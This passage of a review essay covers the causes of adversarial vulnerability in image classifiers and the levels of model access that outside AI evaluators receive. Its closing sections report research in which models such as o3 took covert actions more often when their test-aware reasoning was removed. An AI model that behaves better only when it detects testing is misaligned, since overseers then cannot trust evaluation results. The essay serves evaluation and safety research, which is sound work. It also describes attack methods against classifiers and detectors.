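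The remaining vulnerability could come from interference in earlier layers. For example, the five-class network could have five hidden units and perpendicular class vectors, but an encoder that mixes the evidence for different classes. Its first unit would compute the evidence for class 1 plus 0.31 times the evidence for classes 2 and 5, minus 0.81 times the evidence for classes 3 and 4. If the other units followed the same pattern, the logits would match the original network's on every input, so the same attacks would work, even though an evaluator who checked only the class vectors would find no overlap. Stevinson and colleagues leave the intermediate layers of image classifiers largely to future work because nobody knows in advance which features those layers store.

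### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training for robustness should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared encoder weights divided by the number of units. The weights for each stored feature form a vector of length about 1, so a network that stores 60 features scores about 3.

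Making each feature rarer led the networks to store more features, and vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training lowered this ratio at a given level of rarity. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

The amount of superposition only partly explained vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks arranged their features in pairs with opposite directions. Strengthening one feature in such a pair gives a negative reading for the other, which a ReLU sets to zero. The robust models were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

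Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the decline and proposed that adversarially trained networks need less overlap because they store fewer features. He planted 30 strong and 70 weak features in the data, intending the weak ones to stand for the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested, even where the ordinary networks kept all 100.

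The exact match depends heavily on how Elimadi built the data. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's size, which comes mostly from the strong features. The budget was therefore roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could erase or fake any weak feature, so keeping them did little to help a network under attack. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, but it does not show that fragile features in photographs are as easy to separate from the rest.

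### Two measures that disagree

The true features of a network trained on photographs are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network computes a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, from a layer's activations. It then approximates the activations by adding up the matching directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by their strengths. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many features can be active, or how strongly.

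Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s that were adversarially trained at different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate. They also found that images altered by projected gradient descent activated an average of 351 features in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary images. One-step attacks barely changed the number of active features.

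Both results fit the theory, but neither measures overlap directly. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. However, adversarial training might also make activations simpler or confine them to fewer directions, and either change could make them easier to reconstruct regardless of the angles between features. Shi and colleagues also say that untested confounds of this kind limit the result.

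Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured something else with the same tool. They added up how strongly each autoencoder feature was active over many images, and divided by the total to get its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. Bereska and colleagues checked this measure against the known weights of toy models and found a correlation of 0.94.

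By this measure, adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. The effective number of features as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the deepest layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

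Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to drop some. They say this contradicts the simple form of the superposition theory, which predicts fewer features in every case.

The two ResNet-18 studies can both be right, because their measures of superposition can rank the same networks in opposite orders. Suppose network P uses 1,000 features equally often, with eight present in each image, and network Q uses 100 features equally often, with 16 present in each image. An ideal autoencoder limited to eight active features can reconstruct P's activations perfectly but misses half of the features in each of Q's images. P therefore has less superposition than Q when measured by reconstruction error but, if their layers are the same width, ten times as much when measured by effective features. The studies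 also used different photographs and attack strengths.

Neither measure includes the angles between feature directions, which determine the attack in Stevinson and colleagues' formula. A layer could gain features and still become more robust if their directions were better arranged, for example in opposite pairs.

Both studies also depend on how well the autoencoders recover the real features. Bereska and colleagues found that when the penalty on activity was weak, the feature count kept growing with the size of the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several. They recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings. Shi and colleagues cite other researchers who kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values and found that it scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common tests.

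### Explanations from the shape of the boundary

Other researchers explain vulnerability by where the decision boundary lies rather than by what the units represent. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. Most random mixtures of these directions reached the boundary at similar distances.

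This is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. Paiton and colleagues also confirmed that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design did.

The class vectors in the last layer cannot fully explain the 50 directions. If a ten-class network were entirely linear, its label would depend on only nine differences between logits, and a search for perpendicular directions that change the label would end after nine. Most of the 50 directions must therefore involve the nonlinear layers before the class scores.

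Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions are filled by the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They used the participation ratio, which is high when the images vary about equally in many directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set that fills nearly all the dimensions comes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the set had fewer dimensions, though even the most robust networks had about 250.

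The direction of cause and effect is unclear, partly because of how Salvatore and colleagues collected the images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was 90% confident. A fragile network reaches that confidence after a slight adjustment, so the collected images are still almost pure noise, and noise varies in every direction. The high dimension may therefore be a result of the boundary being close rather than the cause.

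The number of input dimensions also affects vulnerability, as the linear explanation of adversarial examples implies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the smallest change needed for a given attack success rate falls as image resolution rises. It also finds that real image data violate key assumptions of existing theories, and suggests that high-dimensional geometry alone may not explain vulnerability.

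Geometric studies of the decision boundary do not conflict with superposition. They describe where the boundary is, and superposition is one proposal for how the weights produce it. Other proposals could lead to the same boundary, so measuring it cannot show which one is right.

### Vulnerability without a shortage of space

Training can make a network fragile even when the network has enough capacity to be robust. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for data made of k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and at distance √d from the origin, and each of the two classes contains about half of the clusters. A robust network exists for this problem. It gives each cluster its own unit and withstands L2 changes on the order of √d.

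Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a different network, in which each unit's weights are roughly the average of all the cluster centres in one class. This network classifies ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but changes of size about √(d/k) can fool it. With 100 clusters, that is about a tenth of what the robust network withstands, up to a constant. The attacker subtracts a little of every cluster centre in the correct class, and the unit that averages those centres adds up the small reductions.

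The attack resembles one on superposed features because it combines many small changes to parts of the input that should be irrelevant. But here the cause is that the network merges the clusters, even though the data have more than enough dimensions to keep them apart. The network then can't recover which cluster an input came from, so the clusters aren't superposed in the usual sense, which requires that the network can read back each stored feature.

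The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If superposition causes the vulnerability, a network needs more dimensions or fewer features to become robust, and Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and capacity. Li and colleagues proved that their network becomes as robust as possible if it is trained with a label for each cluster instead of only two class labels. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also improved robustness.

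### Sufficient, but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their toy task supports this claim, because adversarial examples appeared with compression and disappeared without it. As Shi and colleagues point out, the test removed overlap by changing the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes. It could not have removed overlap at a fixed width, because a layer with more features than dimensions must have some.

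Simple models can be vulnerable without superposition. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has a single score and no hidden layer where features could be crowded together, yet it misclassified nearly every altered digit. The averaging networks of Li and colleagues are another example.

Whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in large networks is still an open question. Gorton and Lewis think it might be, and argue that it could explain six well-known facts about adversarial examples, including transfer and the noisy look of the changes. They concede that they cannot alter superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changes as a result. Their experiments on ResNet-18 changed robustness and looked for an effect on superposition, which is the reverse of the test needed to support the theory.

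Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism persists in larger models, because models store more features as they gain dimensions. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so superposition might matter most in networks short of capacity and be secondary elsewhere. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks. To find out, a researcher would have to reduce the overlap between features in the middle layers of a trained classifier, keep its accuracy on ordinary images, and measure whether attacks need larger changes to the image.

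## How much access to require, and what it costs

Tracing a failure to its cause usually requires access to a model's weights, but evaluators cannot always get them, and using them takes time and skill. How much access an evaluation needs depends on its purpose. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing robustness: to defend against a real attacker, to find a model's worst-case failures, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. A company that wants to stop spammers who cannot see inside its filter needs a different test from one that wants to know the worst mistake a self-driving car's vision system could make.

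The table compares three levels of access. The entries are typical and vary from case to case.

| | Queries only | Gradients and activations through a controlled interface | All the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | High for attacks, which often need thousands of queries per image | Low for attacks, since one backward pass gives a whole gradient | Low for attacks, but a proof can take many minutes per image |
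| Expert time | Low, since the same tools work on any model | Moderate, since an unusual defence needs its own attack | High, since tracing a cause means testing many parts of the network |
| Realism | Matches an outsider who can only use the service | Matches an attacker who has a close copy of the model | Matches an insider, a thief, or anyone at all if the weights are public |
| Secrecy of the model | Best protected | The weights stay with the developer, but the returned values can reveal some of them | A leak would expose the whole model |
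| Repeatability | Poor if the developer updates or withdraws the model | Good while the developer keeps the same version available | Best, since anyone with the same files can repeat the test |
| Conclusion supported | The model fails on these inputs, or depends on this property of them | A tighter upper limit on robust accuracy, and evidence about which activations matter | A proof covering every permitted change, or the parts responsible for a failure |

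Deeper access can also save experts time. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months of testing, which repeats work its developer has already done.

Whether other people can repeat an evaluation also depends on the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators keep access to a model version after the company replaces it. Other people can then repeat the tests, and the company cannot publish only its best runs.

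### Whether to assume that the attacker knows everything

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from queries.

Suppose a defence for the four-pixel classifier always adds 0.3 to the "cat" logit and −0.2 to the "dog" logit, and the developer keeps both numbers secret. An attacker who knows the classifier expects logits of 1.10 and 1.00 for the cat image. The service returns 1.40 and 0.80, so the attacker can recover both secret numbers by subtracting the expected logits. Random numbers drawn anew for each query would be an acceptable secret, because learning one draw does not reveal the next.

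Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object that an all-knowing attacker is often unrealistic when a classifier is paired with a detector for suspicious inputs. They argue that an attacker would need an insider's help to learn the classifier, the detector and the detector's alarm threshold, and that organisations have other ways to stop insiders, such as limiting what each employee can see. They add that every detector trades off missed attacks against false alarms, so a defender who knows nothing about the attacker may find it impossible to stop one who knows everything about the defence.

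One proposal is to test against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. Such an attacker could build a good surrogate for the classifier by querying it, but often cannot query the detector.

They also report how often an attack on a CIFAR-10 network both changed the label and escaped detection. Larger changes to an image are more likely to cause a wrong label but are easier to detect, so the attacker does best with a change of intermediate size. At that size, the attack succeeded on about 13% of images when the attacker knew only the classifier, and on about 25% when the attacker also knew the detector.

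Carlini and colleagues are right that a secret design is a poor basis for security, because a company cannot replace a leaked design as easily as a leaked key. Whether the attacker is realistic also matters little when the aim is to measure the worst case, since the attack is then just a way to search for failures. Miller and colleagues' assumption about the detector is fragile because, as they acknowledge, a system that answers "don't know" to suspicious inputs lets an attacker query the detector after all.

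Miller and colleagues are right that a pass-or-fail test would hide a useful result. A detector that stops about three-quarters of altered images, even when the attacker knows how it works, makes attacks harder. Their 25% attack success rate is still only a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. A developer can publish both figures and the false alarm rate, so readers can choose the figure that fits their situation.

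Miller and colleagues suggest choosing one of several detectors at random for each input, so that even an insider could not predict which one would run. This also meets Carlini and colleagues' standard, because the list of detectors can be public.

### The case against relying on queries

The dispute over access is sharpest for commercial models, most of which are now large language models whose developers keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit of these models. Auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which inputs they think of. They also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

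Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model changes its answers to please users with particular political views. Queries can reveal this behavior but cannot rule it out. They argue that if no classifier could predict from the model's activations which views a user had expressed, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to those views.

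Huang and Chang's shape-counting network used information that probes could barely detect, which weakens this argument. The auditor would therefore also need to intervene on the activations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for every audit. Queries show how the system actually behaves, work for any design, and avoid some risks of deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access when the stakes are high.

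### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it could expose the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google. They list seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen login details. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information to do their work.

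Even modest access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could work out the size of a model's hidden layers from the probabilities it returns. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

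Developers also have to supply staff to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the released version differs from the tested one. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and one employee who coordinates the evaluation.

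### Access without handing over the weights

Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements that give evaluators the benefits of white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers:

- **A research interface.** The evaluator requests a gradient, an activation or a fine-tuning run, and the developer's computers carry it out and return the result.
- **Running the evaluator's code.** The developer gives the evaluator a mock model and mock data. The evaluator writes and debugs the test on these, then submits the code to run on the real model.
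- **A secure room.** Evaluators work at the developer's offices with full access. Nuclear inspection is the precedent, with more than 300 international inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Contracts and law.** Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest.

A research interface can leak the weights if its designers are careless. A layer multiplies its input by its weights to give its output, so an evaluator who recorded the inputs and outputs of a layer with 512 inputs could solve for all its weights from 512 sufficiently different examples (one more if the layer also adds constants). Gradients can leak weights too. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of a logit is the list of that logit's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that would let developers object to particular requests and have someone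 else decide.

The developer can avoid much of this problem by running the evaluator's code and returning only summary results, such as robust accuracy, though an evaluator who sees something odd then cannot simply look closer. Working on site is more flexible, but evaluators have to travel and the developer has to host them.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. It dates from July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The section on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes well beyond queries. Companies that sign it promise to give evaluation teams:

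- access "as appropriate" to activations, gradients, logits and the model's written reasoning;
- the version of the model with the fewest safety measures;
- relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most evaluations.

They also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators on these terms. They may skip this if the model is similar to one they have already found acceptably safe, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

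The words "as appropriate" leave open how much access is required, so a company could decide that queries are enough. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Queries with basic information might suit a minor update. Partial access, such as fine-tuning and some activations, might suit a large jump in ability. Full access would be for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result. The code does not contain these levels.

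### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly received better black-box access rather than access to model internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the EU code's 20 business days. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

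The non-profit METR tests what AI models can do on their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning and a good deal of private information. METR (2026) used an unredacted copy to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For another review, Anthropic sent METR a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems (METR, 2026), which is close to the secure-room arrangement.

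In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions gradients or activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) likewise describes outside access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited".

Private access can also make evaluators less independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The four companies in the risk report could not veto the whole report, but each could redact its own private information or withdraw without any announcement. METR also acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that the need for good relations with companies had affected its judgements.

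Companies can also withhold access altogether. Anthropic reportedly left the AI Security Institute out of testing before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. This was a first for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. Anthropic had given no public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

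Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 model evaluations from 2025 and 2026, eight of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download.

### Conclusions that internal access changed

Many cases, such as the defences that Croce and Hein re-tested, involve image classifiers, because researchers usually publish these models' weights. The best-documented cases for commercial models concern evaluation awareness, in which a model detects signs that it is being tested and may behave better as a result.

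Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed the parts of the model's written reasoning that mentioned a possible test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who could only send queries would have reported the 13.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The effect went in both directions, as it did with CLIP's attention heads, so simple disruption is unlikely to explain it.

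Anthropic suppressed the internal directions linked to evaluation awareness in two of its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. In Mythos Preview, probes and a tool that translates activations into words found signs of unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while evaluation awareness appeared in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. The suppression experiments are better evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour than the 6.5% figure is.

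Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should have access to activations and to any tools the developer's own staff use to suppress evaluation awareness. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from this access, but its examples support the request. Anthropic's own staff made both of its findings, and an outside evaluator without access to activations could not have checked either.
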